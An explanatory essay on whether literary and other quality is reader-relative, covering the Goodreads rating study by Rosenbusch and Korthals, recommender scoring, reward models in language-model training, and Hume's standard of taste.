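# Reader-relative quality and the choice of target for AI recommendation and ranking

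## Quality scores, ranking systems and the kinds of perspectivism

Recommendation and ranking systems decide which books, films, posts or answers a person sees first, commonly by giving each candidate a score. Perspectivism about quality is a family of views about what such a score can measure when people disagree. The most radical of these views, extreme perspectivism, holds that a judgement of a work reveals so much about the judge and so little about the work that quality should be measured and predicted only for the individual reader. Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, defended this view for books, using 624,320 ratings and reviews from the book-review website Goodreads. They called it a justifiable position for literary research, literary awards and the design of recommendation systems. The journal version, published under the same title (Rosenbusch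 and Korthals, 2026), kept that conclusion.

The argument bears on AI through its extension to recommendation systems. Engineers build or train a system to maximize some quantity, called its target or objective. If the extreme perspectivist is right, a number that is the same for every user is a poor target, at least in matters of taste. How widely the argument applies depends on how systems use scores and on what goes into a rating.

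### From candidates to a ranked list

A recommender works in three steps. It first narrows a huge stock of items to a manageable pool of candidates. On YouTube, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A more precise model, too slow to run on the whole stock, then scores each candidate. Finally, the system shows the user the highest-scoring items, usually after adjustments such as removing items the user has explicitly disliked or ranking newer ones higher.

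X (formerly Twitter) has published much of its recommendation code, so its "For You" timeline is a convenient example of a system in use. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the version released in 2025. That version gathers some 1,700 posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from accounts they don't, and predicts how the user will engage with each. Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe, and a last stage mixes in advertisements.

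*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) divides the scoring step into two parts. A neural network predicts the probability that a given user will reply to a post, repost it, like it and so on, and a weighted sum then combines these probabilities into one score. In the 2023 version of the code, the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The predictions can be right or wrong, but the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

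An invented example shows how that judgement can change a ranking. Suppose the network gives post A a 3% chance of a reply from some user, a 2% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like, and gives post B 1%, 10% and 30%. Under the 2023 weights A scores 0.475 and B scores 0.385, so A ranks first. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the weight on a reply to 5.0. If the other two weights stay the same, A drops to 0.22 and B to 0.30, so B ranks first even though the user and the forecasts haven't changed. Outsiders can only partly check such arithmetic. Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release.

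A single quality score is one number per item or output, the same for every user, that is meant to express how good it is. Researchers who try to predict literary success have used the average rating on a reader platform, the number of copies sold and the Nobel Prize. A personal score predicts how good one particular user will find the item. X's score varies with the user, but it predicts reactions, and people also reply to posts they detest. A personalised score can therefore predict something other than how good the user will find the item. Li and Gao cite a 2025 audit by Milli and colleagues, which found that the timeline amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want.

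### Reward models as scorers

Language models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback go through the same kind of scoring step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this training in three stages. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use these to train a reward model, a second model that scores AI outputs. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring ones.

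The usual reward model learns from pairs. It assigns each response a score r, and the chance that a judge prefers response i to response j depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores one point higher than another is preferred about 73% of the time. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 4 is meaningful only relative to another score. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons and advises against reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

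A reward model most clearly resembles a recommender in best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the top one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes this as using the reward model as a reranker. It warns that if the reward model is flawed, a larger N can make the results worse, because a longer search is more likely to find a response that exploits the flaw. Training against a reward model goes further than reranking because it changes what the language model writes, whereas a recommender only picks from works that already exist.

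The standard reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single quality score. Unless the prompt describes the person asking, the score does not depend on who they are. Suppose 100 people compare a terse answer with a long one and 60 prefer the terse one. A model that fits these votes exactly scores the terse answer higher by ln(60/40), about 0.41. A system that always returns the top scorer gives the terse answer to everybody, including people who would prefer the long one. With a different mix of labellers, the long answer could have won. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out more generally that pooled comparisons do not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score reflects a rule for combining people's preferences, and the choice of labellers is part of that rule.

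### The parts of a rating

To see what the extreme perspectivist objects to, it helps to take a rating apart. Let r_ui be the rating that user u gives to item i. Then

r_ui = m + a_u + b_i + t_ui + e_ui

The first term, m, is the mean of all ratings. Leniency, a_u, is the user's tendency to give high or low ratings whatever the item. Shared taste, b_i, is the part of the rating that depends on the item and is the same for all users. Private taste, t_ui, depends on the match between this user and this item. The remainder, e_ui, is noise, such as the effect of a bad mood or a slip of the finger, which could change the rating from one day to the next.

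The first four terms are standard in recommender design. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, used them to predict ratings, and models of this family made up most of their winning entries in the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average, and a harsh critic called Joe rates films 0.3 below average, so the estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.9. Private taste then shifts the estimate up or down. The table below adds private taste, a horror film and a second user, Maria, with invented figures for all three. The table omits noise because no one can predict it.

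| | Joe, *Titanic* | Joe, horror film | Maria, *Titanic* | Maria, horror film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean (m) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Leniency (a_u) | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Shared taste (b_i) | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Private taste (t_ui) | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 3.6 |

A recommender should offer Joe the horror film and Maria *Titanic*. Joe's harshness plays no part in that. Subtract the ratings that one user gives to two items, i and j, and both the mean and the leniency cancel:

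r_ui − r_uj = (b_i − b_j) + (t_ui − t_uj) + (e_ui − e_uj)

If Joe were as generous as Maria, his two predictions would rise to 4.2 and 4.5, with the horror film still ahead. If users differed only in leniency, by however much, one ranking would suit them all. Shared taste and private taste can both change the order. Here shared taste puts *Titanic* 0.7 ahead, but Joe's private taste favours the horror film by 1.0, so it ranks first for him. A system that ranked by b_i alone would therefore serve Maria well and Joe badly.

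The same cancellation happens when a labeller compares two responses for a reward model, since the labeller's leniency applies equally to both. Leniency doesn't cancel when different people rate different items. *Predicting Literary Quality* (Bizzoni, Lassen and colleagues, 2022) found that, in a collection of Danish book reviews, newspapers gave an average of 4.1 out of 6 and blogs 4.5. Bloggers may be more lenient, or they may pick books they expect to like, and the raw averages are consistent with both explanations. A book reviewed mostly by bloggers may get a higher average than it would have got from newspapers.

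b_i records what raters have in common, which is not necessarily a response to the item's merit. Koren and colleagues mention that mass advertising, for example, can sway ratings without reflecting an item's longer-term character.

### Weak, mild and extreme perspectivism

The vocabulary comes from a debate about labelling data for language technology. Developers building a program to detect offensive comments, for example, might ask several people to label each one. Conventionally, they then merge the answers into one "gold" label, such as the majority vote. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* that this loses the information about who disagreed. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace how the field's attitude to that loss has changed. Older statistical models, going back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, assume that each item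 has one hidden true label and treat disagreement as labellers' errors. Later models predict each labeller's answer separately, on the assumption that disagreement carries information.

Bizzoni and colleagues applied these terms to the study of literature. Under weak perspectivism, each rating is a noisy measurement of one underlying quality, so the average of many ratings approaches it. They compare this to measuring a table many times with an imperfect ruler. Under mild perspectivism, the position they favour, one should measure quality separately for each group of readers, such as critics and lay readers. Under extreme perspectivism, which they call strong, one should measure and predict quality only for the individual reader.

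In terms of the rating model, a weak perspectivist wants to estimate b_i and hopes that everything else averages out. A mild perspectivist estimates a separate b_i for each group. An extreme perspectivist wants to estimate the sum b_i + t_ui for each reader and sees no use in reporting b_i on its own.

The meanings of "weak" and "strong" perspectivism have changed somewhat. According to Khurana and colleagues, perspectivism in current language technology is weak when developers consider several viewpoints only while labelling data, and strong when the finished model's output reflects them too. This distinction concerns stages of engineering, so one can adopt strong perspectivism in this sense without any theory of what quality is.

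In the literary version, strong perspectivism, as Rosenbusch and Korthals describe it, counts even a single review score as an accurate measurement of a book's quality, though one that may not generalise to other readers. Taken literally, this rules out e_ui, which is hard to maintain because people are inconsistent with themselves. Xu and Jurgens report a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that labellers gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Extreme perspectivism is more plausible if it allows that a reader's rating can misstate that reader's own view.

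### Three claims that are easy to run together

Arguments about perspectivism tend to shift between three claims. The descriptive claim is that readers' ratings of the same work differ. The metaphysical claim is that no work is better than another. The design claim is that systems should not optimise one score. Rosenbusch and Korthals touch on all three. Their title reads like the metaphysical question, but they report descriptive data and finish with a recommendation about design.

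Differences in readers' ratings do not show that quality itself depends on the reader. People also disagree where there is a right answer, because they misread the instructions or stop paying attention, and Khurana and colleagues separate these errors from real differences of perspective. The same spread of ratings could arise if some books are better than others and many readers judge them poorly, or if there is no fact about which books are better.

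The metaphysics of quality does not settle the design either. Someone convinced that *Middlemarch* is a greater novel than any thriller can still want an app to offer a tired traveller a thriller, and someone who thinks literary merit is an illusion may still find a single score useful. When a site has no data on a new visitor's private taste, its best guess for each book is m + b_i, which is the same for every newcomer. A jury with one prize to give also has to settle on one order, whatever its members believe about beauty.

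So the design claim needs its own support, and Rosenbusch and Korthals mention some of the conditions it depends on. They expect recommendation engines to work even though general ratings predict so little, provided that the preferences the engines measure are stable enough and highly predictive of enjoyment. They also limit their advice to professionally published books, which have already passed an editor. Both conditions matter. A forecast of private taste that is mostly error could serve readers worse than the average rating would.

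Private taste could justify moving from the descriptive claim to the design claim, if there is enough of it and a system can predict it from the little it knows about a reader. Even then, the move is justified only where the system's purpose is to please that reader. Differences in leniency cannot justify it, because they don't change any reader's ranking, and neither can noise, because no system can predict it.

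## The case that literary merit depends on the reader

Rosenbusch and Korthals, of the University of Amsterdam, treat it as beyond dispute that an author can improve a book by fixing its typos and spoil it by adding irrelevant material. They also cite evidence that at least one piece of standard writing advice works. When Tankard and Hendrickson tested "show, don't tell" in 1996, people found a sentence about waking in a drenching sweat with a racing heart more interesting than one about waking up frightened. Advice about plot has less support. Boyd and colleagues looked at 60,000 works of fiction in 2020 and found no benefit in choosing any one narrative structure over another. Rosenbusch and Korthals therefore ask how much of a rating comes from the book and how much from the reader.

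Whether literary merit depends on the reader matters to anyone who trains a model to predict literary success. Publishers can use its predictions to decide which authors to invest in, so a badly chosen target can affect what the public gets to read. If average ratings and prizes are only weakly related to whether a given reader will enjoy a book, even a model that predicts them perfectly is little help to that reader.

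### Expectations from research on jokes

Earlier research found that how much taste depends on the person judging varies widely between fields. In the studies that Rosenbusch and Korthals review, judgements of facial beauty depend about equally on the face and on the person looking at it, while tastes in paintings, architecture and textiles are more personal than tastes in faces or natural scenes. Experts largely agree on the quality of news sites, but reviewers of scientific manuscripts often disagree with one another.

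For short texts meant to entertain, the closest precedent was Rosenbusch's own work on humour. *The Relative Importance of Joke and Audience Characteristics in Eliciting Amusement* (Rosenbusch, Evans and Zeelenberg, 2022) reported five studies with between 118 and 54,905 participants each, all pre-registered with their hypotheses and planned analyses. The researchers divided the variation in funniness ratings into differences between jokes, differences between people, and the match between a particular person and a particular joke. People accounted for more of the variation than jokes did, and the match accounted for the most.

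Rosenbusch's *Why do people laugh?* illustrates the size of the effect with joke ratings. If one person gave a joke a score of 10, a randomly chosen second person had an 11% chance of also giving it a 10, while the first person had a 41% chance of giving a 10 to another randomly chosen joke. The paper's practical advice was to know your audience rather than look for the best joke in the world.

Rosenbusch and Korthals took their predictions for books directly from the results for written jokes. They pre-registered three:

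- Differences between readers would account for 30% to 38% of the variance in ratings.
- Differences between books would account for 5% to 9%.
- The readers' share would be more than three times the books' share.

### Half a million ratings

The researchers collected the data with a program that inserted random numbers into the Goodreads web address and stopped after 300,000 attempts. It took up to twenty randomly chosen reviews from each user it reached. The researchers left out private accounts and anyone with fewer than two reviews. This left 566,121 ratings, from one to five stars, by 67,012 people of 49,674 books, or about eight ratings per person and eleven per book. The total of 624,320 in the abstract also includes 58,199 written reviews. Because the program picked users and not books, the sample consists mainly of ordinary readers and whatever they happened to rate, including non-fiction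 as well as novels.

Their statistical model is a shorter version of the rating model used for recommender systems. It has one intercept for each reader and one for each book:

r_ui = m + a_u + b_i + residual

The two intercepts, a_u and b_i, correspond to the terms for leniency and shared taste in the fuller model, and the residual combines private taste with noise. The variance share of books is then

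Var(b) / [Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(residual)]

and the share of readers has Var(a) on top instead.

Readers accounted for 30.28% of the variance and books for 3.53%, a ratio of 8.58. The readers' share was just inside the range the researchers had predicted, and the ratio was far above three. The books' share was below its predicted range, so on this measure books differ from one another even less than the joke data had suggested.

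The uncertainty around these figures is small. When Rosenbusch and Korthals resampled the data, the results ranged from 3.42% to 3.68% for books and from 30.06% to 30.51% for readers. They had registered 100 rounds of resampling but ran only ten because they considered more unnecessary with such a large sample.

In this model, the share of rating variance due to books equals the expected correlation between two randomly chosen readers' ratings of the same book, about 0.04 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The share due to readers equals the expected correlation between one reader's ratings of two different books, about 0.30. A reader's rating of an unrelated book therefore predicts their rating of a given book much better than another reader's rating of that book does. When one reader had given a book one star, there was a 50% chance that another reader would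 give it five.

In a simulation, Rosenbusch and Korthals found that averaging many raters' scores, which should cancel out individual errors, still did not give a reliable measure of a book's quality. They drew more and more raters for a book, averaged their scores, and compared the result with one further reader's rating and with the book's average in the whole dataset. Both correlations stayed far below the usual standards for reliability, even though the second was biased upward because the sampled ratings formed part of the overall average.

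### Looking for readers who agree

The readers whose opinions count could agree with one another even if the figure for the whole website is low. Rosenbusch and Korthals therefore repeated the analysis on several subsamples, each removing a possible source of spurious disagreement. In the last column, the ratios for fiction, rarely rated books, the sample without uniform raters and genre readers follow from the shares beside them.

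| Sample | Books' share | Readers' share | Readers ÷ books |
|---|---|---|---|
| All star ratings | 3.53% | 30.28% | 8.6 |
| Written fiction only | 3.23% | 29.61% | 9.2 |
| The half of books with the fewest ratings | 3.23% | 40.76% | 12.6 |
| Without users who rate everything the same | 4.30% | 23.14% | 5.4 |
| Readers within a genre they like | 3.86% | 22.63% | 5.9 |
| Experienced reviewers | 7.67% | 18.19% | 2.4 |
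| Sentiment of written reviews | 4.14% | 13.85% | 3.4 |

Restricting the sample to written fiction hardly changed the results. Removing users who gave every book the same rating had a larger effect. Some of these users keep a list of favourites on Goodreads, some have rated only a couple of books, and some may love everything. Their ratings were about 12% of the total. Removing them was bound to lower readers' share of the variance, since a person who always gives five stars is an extreme case of a reader effect. Readers still accounted for more than five times as much variance as books.

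Someone who rarely reads romance may mark a romance down for being one, and a sample full of such readers would show disagreement even if romance fans agreed perfectly with each other. To test for this, Rosenbusch and Korthals kept only ratings by people who had already given four or five stars to at least two books of the same genre. They counted two books as the same genre if they shared three of the twenty most common genre tags, or had identical tags where a book had fewer than three. In the remaining 433,149 ratings, the readers' share fell, perhaps because fans give higher ratings overall, while the books' share rose only from 3.53% to 3.86%. Fans of a genre are somewhat less likely to dislike its books, but they don't agree much more about which ones are good.

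Experience made the biggest difference. Among 5,464 users who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, the books' share doubled to 7.67% and the readers' share fell to 18.19%. This is the result least favourable to extreme perspectivism, and Rosenbusch and Korthals acknowledge that practised reviewers approximate a book's average rating better than casual readers do. They argue that this is no use to a reader choosing a book, because an expert's score remains virtually uncorrelated with any other individual's enjoyment.

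### What reviewers write about

Star ratings can also be unreliable because Goodreads doesn't ask for proof that a user has bought or read a book. Some people may rate books they have only skimmed, or rate them to impress others. Such ratings would inflate the readers' share and hide real agreement. Writing a review takes more thought, and most of the reviews predate ChatGPT-style tools, so Rosenbusch and Korthals expected fewer of them to be fake.

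They used a small language model, DistilBERT, to classify each of the 58,199 written reviews as positive or negative. A yes-or-no outcome has no ordinary residual variance, so they assumed that each review reflects a continuous level of approval and is positive when that level passes a threshold. The absolute shares of variance depend on this assumption, but their ratio does not. Reviewers accounted for 13.85% of the variance and books for 4.14%, a ratio of 3.36. The gap is much smaller than in the star ratings, mainly because the reviewers' share fell. The books' share barely rose, which counts against the idea that careless ratings had obscured a consensus.

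Readers who disagree about a book's overall worth could still see the same things in it. Two readers might both notice good characters and a slow plot, but one minds the plot more. If so, readers would share a set of criteria and differ only in how much weight they give each one. To test this, Rosenbusch and Korthals had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, mark 26,699 reviews of fiction for five subjects: whether the reviewer felt bored, addicted or confused, and whether the review mentioned the characters or the author's style or skill. As a control, it also marked whether each review contained a plot summary, because books were unlikely to differ much in how often they prompt one. On 200 reviews that people had also marked, the model was right 98.6% of the time.

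The researchers then drew pairs of reviews, some by the same person about different books and some by different people about the same book. For each subject they calculated how much likelier it was to appear in one review if it appeared in the other:

P(subject | in the other review) / P(subject | not in the other review)

A ratio of 1 would mean that the other review gives no information. For feeling addicted, the ratio was about 2 when the same person wrote both reviews and about 1.5 when both were about the same book. The other subjects followed the same pattern, and summaries were especially characteristic of the person. The book does affect the review, since 1.5 is well above 1, but the reviewer's habits affect it more.

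Rosenbusch and Korthals speculate from this that readers may be applying different criteria altogether, rather than weighing shared criteria differently. They allow for exceptions, such as Italo Calvino's *If on a Winter's Night a Traveler*. When they looked it up on Goodreads in September 2024, nearly all of the latest reviews called it confusing or at least challenging, though some reviewers had enjoyed that. Readers of a sufficiently unusual book can therefore notice the same quality and still disagree about its value.

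### From the shares to extreme perspectivism

Two people's ratings of the same book barely correlate, so a stranger's rating is almost useless to someone who wants to know whether they will enjoy it. Rosenbusch and Korthals say that people looking for an enjoyable read shouldn't place any value on a stranger's opinion.

Differences between books account for only 3.53% of the variation in enjoyment, which counts against weak perspectivism. A defender of that view can reply that noise is no objection, because enough measurements will reveal the true value. Rosenbusch and Korthals can accept that a stable average exists and still deny that it measures what a reader wants to know, because even a perfectly known average would leave nearly all of the variation unexplained.

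Mild perspectivism is harder to dismiss. On this view, the general public is a mixture of groups, each with a fairly settled opinion, so disagreement should shrink once the groups are separated. The subsamples partly test this. Separating out genre fans raised the books' share by a third of a percentage point, and separating out experienced reviewers brought it to under 8%. If groups like these contain almost as much disagreement as the public at large, giving each group its own quality score repeats the original problem on a smaller scale. The next smaller unit is the individual reader, so Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that one should apply "extreme perspectivism when talking about the enjoyability of books". However, they did not try every grouping. Bizzoni and colleagues proposed dividing readers by professional expertise and by gender. The experienced Goodreads reviewers roughly match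 the first division, but the study did not divide readers by gender.

If all readers used the same criteria, a system could score each book once on every criterion and let readers set the weights. The finding about subjects rules this out. Editors of scientific journals sometimes improve agreement among reviewers by giving them narrow rubrics, and Rosenbusch and Korthals consider what a rubric for fiction might look like. Its criteria could include whether the protagonist has some desirable trait, or whether adverbs stay below a certain frequency. AI models could probably fill in such rubrics for thousands of books. They say it is still an open question whether the answers would come close to one person's enjoyment, because reading preferences vary with motives and personality.

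The joke research could strengthen the case made from the book data. In the Goodreads model, books and readers together account for about 34% of the variance. The remaining 66% is private taste and noise, which cannot be separated with only one rating per reader and book. The case for extreme perspectivism depends most on private taste, since the reader's intercept may reflect only leniency. For jokes, the match between person and joke was the largest component of the variance. If books are similar, much of the unexplained 66% is private taste, and a score for the individual reader would capture preferences that an average cannot.

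### Prizes, rankings and recommendations

In literary research, extreme perspectivism undermines the common practice of training a model to predict a book's average rating or prizes and calling this a prediction of quality. Rosenbusch and Korthals think a ranking cannot predict whether a particular person will like the books on it, but they do not want to abolish rankings or awards. A ranking can show what is currently popular or well marketed, and a themed list or a prize can direct readers to subjects that interest them. They also want people to keep writing and reading reviews, which add a social side to reading and offer new perspectives on a book.

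The advice for recommendation systems is more drastic: they can largely discard general ratings and rankings, and completely discard the scores of individual readers. Personal recommendation can still work, but it needs stable and predictive preferences, accurate measurement of them, and a reliable way to find matching books. The Goodreads study estimates how little an average helps, but it did not test any of these conditions or estimate how much a personal prediction would help.

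In *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques*, Rosenbusch and Visser (2023) ran two studies in which some 5,500 people each rated ten jokes, and trained models to predict ratings that had been held back. In the first study, the two best predictors of a person's rating of a joke were how that person had rated other jokes and how other people had rated the same joke. Personality, mood, age and gender added very little. In the second study, knowing whether the person understood the joke and found it friendly or aggressive also helped, though a recommender could hardly learn that before showing the joke.

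These results support the idea that a system can learn about a person from past ratings, but the ratings were not very stable. When 407 participants rated the same jokes again, most within a week, their earlier and later scores correlated at only 0.49. Rosenbusch and Visser still recommended concentrating on the audience, especially people's past ratings, "while not discarding average stimulus performance", because a joke's success with other people was a better predictor than any personality trait. The later book study's advice to readers and recommenders is more critical of averages.

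This harsher advice applies only to professionally published books. That fits the admission that typos and irrelevant passages make a book worse, because few edited books still differ in this way. Among unedited manuscripts, differences between the books might account for a much larger share of the variation, and the study gives no reason to stop correcting manuscripts. The claim is that once books reach a professional standard, their remaining differences matter little compared with the differences between readers.

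### Changes in the 2026 version

Rosenbusch and Korthals posted their preprint in March 2025. The 2026 version in the *Journal of Computational Literary Studies* has the subtitle *An Analysis of Reader Responses*, and its abstract describes the findings more cautiously than the preprint's.

According to the preprint's abstract, the "actual book contents" of professionally published books did not predict a random reader's enjoyment. In the most important change, Rosenbusch and Korthals replaced the contents with the average rating in the abstract of the journal version. This is more accurate, because the variance analysis never examined what was in the books. A book's intercept records only how far its ratings tend to lie above or below the mean. Suppose a novel contains a hundred pages on whaling, which delight half its readers and bore the other half. The contents then strongly affect every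 reader's enjoyment, but the two reactions cancel out and the intercept stays near zero. So the contents can predict a lot once we know who is reading, even if the average predicts little. The new wording drops a claim that the data could not support, without weakening the case for personal scores.

The preprint said that reviews carry "up to ten times" more information about the reviewer than about the book. The journal version also changes this, to "substantially more". The old figure loosely summarised ratios of 8.6 in the full sample, 12.6 for rarely rated books and 2.4 among experienced reviewers. The preprint's abstract said that evaluations generalise more across experienced reviewers than across casual readers. The journal version says "somewhat more" and adds that convergence remains limited.

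The claim is similarly qualified in the show notes for *Book Ratings and Recommendations*, a March interview with Rosenbusch on the podcast Data Skeptic (2026). According to the notes, differences between readers "often" matter more than differences between books, and this applies to "many" professionally published books, not all. The conclusion in favour of extreme perspectivism is as strong as before.

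## The case that some works are better than others

People who say taste is personal still argue about novels and complain when a prize goes to one they think undeserving. The Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to explain this in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He granted that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, which seems to make every reader's response equally valid. Yet nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks the minor poet and translator John Ogilby as Milton's equal. Hume compared that opinion to thinking a molehill as high as Tenerife.

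Hume added that the equality of tastes sounds plausible when two works are close in merit, and absurd only when they are far apart. Editors reject the worst manuscripts before publication, so a follower of Hume can accept much of what Rosenbusch and Korthals found among professionally published books and still hold that some works are better than others.

### Hume's good judges

According to Hume, certain qualities in works naturally please or displease people, but many readers are in no state to respond to them. A distracted or prejudiced reader is a poor judge of poems, just as someone with a fever is a poor judge of flavours. In a story Hume takes from *Don Quixote*, two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a cask. One calls it good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron, and people laugh at them both. Both turn out to be right when someone empties the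 cask and finds an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

Each relative had detected something that was really in the wine, although their reports differed. The same could be true of the Goodreads reviewers, who tended to write about different subjects even when reviewing the same book. They may have noticed different parts of the book while judging it by the same criteria.

Hume calls the relatives' ability delicacy of taste, and makes it one of five marks of a good judge. The second is practice with the art, which includes reading an important work more than once because a first reading is hurried. The third is comparison with many other works, since someone who knows only crude ballads will overrate them. The fourth is freedom from prejudice. A good judge sets aside any friendship with the author and tries to see the work as its intended audience would. The fifth is good sense, which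 a reader needs to see how the parts of a work fit together and serve its purpose. Hume defines the standard of taste as the joint verdict of people with all five marks, and admits that they are rare.

That standard is a different target from an average rating, which gives practised and careless readers the same weight. The standard also implies that agreement should rise with experience. Agreement did rise with experience among the Goodreads reviewers, but it remained low.

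Hume expected even good judges to disagree about some things. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Some people prefer the sublime and others prefer mockery, and most of us respond more readily to characters who resemble the people of our own age and country. These differences are blameless, and no standard can settle them. "We choose our favourite author as we do our friend," Hume writes. A critic with such a preference goes wrong only by condemning every other kind of writing. In terms of the rating model, this position allows for both shared and private taste. Unlike extreme perspectivism, it treats some of the remaining disagreement as error.

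### The test of time

One objection to Hume's way of identifying good judges is that it is circular. The philosopher Peter Kivy set out the objection in three steps: good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and we find out whether critics have the five marks by checking whether they approve good works. Any clique could pass such a test, since admirers of bad verse could certify one another by their shared love of it.

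Some of the marks cause no difficulty because they are questions of fact, such as whether a critic has practice or a grudge against the author. Delicacy is harder, because it means noticing what makes a work beautiful or ugly, and that seems to require already knowing which works are beautiful and which are ugly. Windsor (2023) replies in *Not Circular* that Hume has another way of identifying good works. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and Rome and still pleased them in eighteenth-century Paris and London, long after any fashion or favouritism had worn off. We can observe this without knowing who the good judges are.

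The rest of the reply builds on those surviving works, from which critics derive general rules about what pleases and displeases. Critics can then test whether a person notices, in a subtle case, a quality whose effect that person accepts in an obvious one. The rules serve the same purpose as the key in the cask. Windsor's example is Caravaggio's *Supper at Emmaus*, in which one disciple's hand is too large for its distance from the viewer. Suppose two visitors agree that bad proportions are a fault in a painting of this kind, though not in a cubist one. If only one of them noticed the hand, the other has to admit that the first saw more. People who keep passing such tests can judge new works, which haven't yet had time to show whether they will last.

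This answers the charge of circularity, but the test of time is unreliable. Caravaggio's reputation collapsed in the mid-seventeenth century and did not recover until the early twentieth. Hume also thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, but later readers have mostly preferred Bunyan. In *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, Robson defends a more cautious version of the test. If suitable critics in different periods keep judging a work excellent, that is good evidence that it is excellent. Failing the test shows very little, because many works disappeared and critics have systematically undervalued others because of the artist's sex, race or class. As training data, the canon can therefore supply examples of good books, but a model that treats every forgotten book as bad will also learn the old prejudices.

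Another question is why these five marks should count. Hume thought everyone would agree that they are valuable in a critic. Windsor mentions plausible exceptions: people may appreciate some dance music best while intoxicated, and the art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without studying them at length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes a related regress, in which someone must judge whether the judge has made the right comparisons or has enough delicacy. Hume has good grounds for saying that some readers notice more than others, but it is less clear why the others should like what those readers like.

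### Measuring the same table

Weak perspectivism does without good judges altogether. It relies on averaging, as with repeated measurements of a table. Suppose that each person's measurement is typically off by 2 centimetres. If σ is the typical error of one measurement and n is the number of measurements, then

typical error of the average = σ / √n

When 100 people measure a table, their average is typically off by only 0.2 centimetres, even if none of them measures well. Their disagreement is no reason to doubt that the table has a length, and a weak perspectivist sees disagreement about books the same way.

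The formula assumes that the errors are independent and not all biased in the same direction. If everyone copies the first person's figure, 100 measurements are no more accurate than one. If all the rulers are too short, the average will settle on the wrong length. Book ratings can have both problems, because readers often see earlier ratings before giving their own, and they choose books they expect to like. If only fans read a fantasy novel, and their private taste adds 0.6 stars on average, its average rating will stay 0.6 stars above what the general public would give it, however many fans rate it.

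Even a perfectly stable average of readers' ratings does not necessarily measure a quality of the work. The average shoe size in a city is stable, but each resident's size is not an inaccurate measurement of one true size. We can check the average of repeated measurements of a table against a better ruler, but we have no such ruler for a novel, so we need some other reason to believe that there is one quality to measure.

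Bizzoni and colleagues see a reason to think some works are better than others in the lasting reputation of works like the *Aeneid*, which western Europe has treated as a masterpiece since the Roman Empire. If quality were entirely a matter of individual taste, it would be hard to explain why certain texts are still admired after their readers have changed so drastically. They also point out that people who put a single number on quality nearly always rely on pooled opinion, since sales figures add up many buyers' choices and committees decide most prizes.

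### The same songs in eight worlds

Lasting popularity is weaker evidence of quality if people copy one another. To measure the effect of copying, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran a music website called Music Lab with 48 songs by unknown bands (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). The 14,341 participants, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song.

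The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds". Every song began with zero downloads in each world, and participants saw only the counts from their own. This let the researchers watch the same market develop eight times, which is impossible with real hits. They measured a song's quality by its popularity among the people who had chosen without seeing any counts.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the independent listeners, with bigger hits and bigger flops. The hits also varied from world to world. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs by popularity instead of arranging them randomly in a grid, and both the inequality and the variation grew. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

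This pattern fits Hume's remark about works that are far apart. Listeners had enough taste in common to keep the top and bottom of the ranking roughly stable, while luck determined much of the order in between. The ranking is therefore not a reliable order of merit from top to bottom, because a song in tenth place might have been thirtieth if the first few visitors had clicked on something else. And since Salganik and colleagues defined quality as popularity among independent listeners, the experiment shows only that these listeners shared some preferences, not that the songs they preferred were better in any further sense.

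A follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, tested whether a false reputation could become a true one. The researchers inverted the songs' popularity ranking, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular, and showed it to some of 12,207 new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the inverted ranking as a whole did not last, partly because the very best songs recovered. The test of time faces a similar difficulty, since each generation inherits Homer's reputation along with the poems. History has run only once, so we can't check how Homer's reputation would have developed under other circumstances.

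### Averages for groups of readers

Mild perspectivism averages judgements separately for each kind of reader. Bizzoni and colleagues argue that a single average hides important differences between readers, and that modelling each reader individually gives up on finding any quality that readers perceive in common. They expect readers of the same kind to agree more with one another than with outsiders, but do not claim that one group's judgement is more correct than another's.

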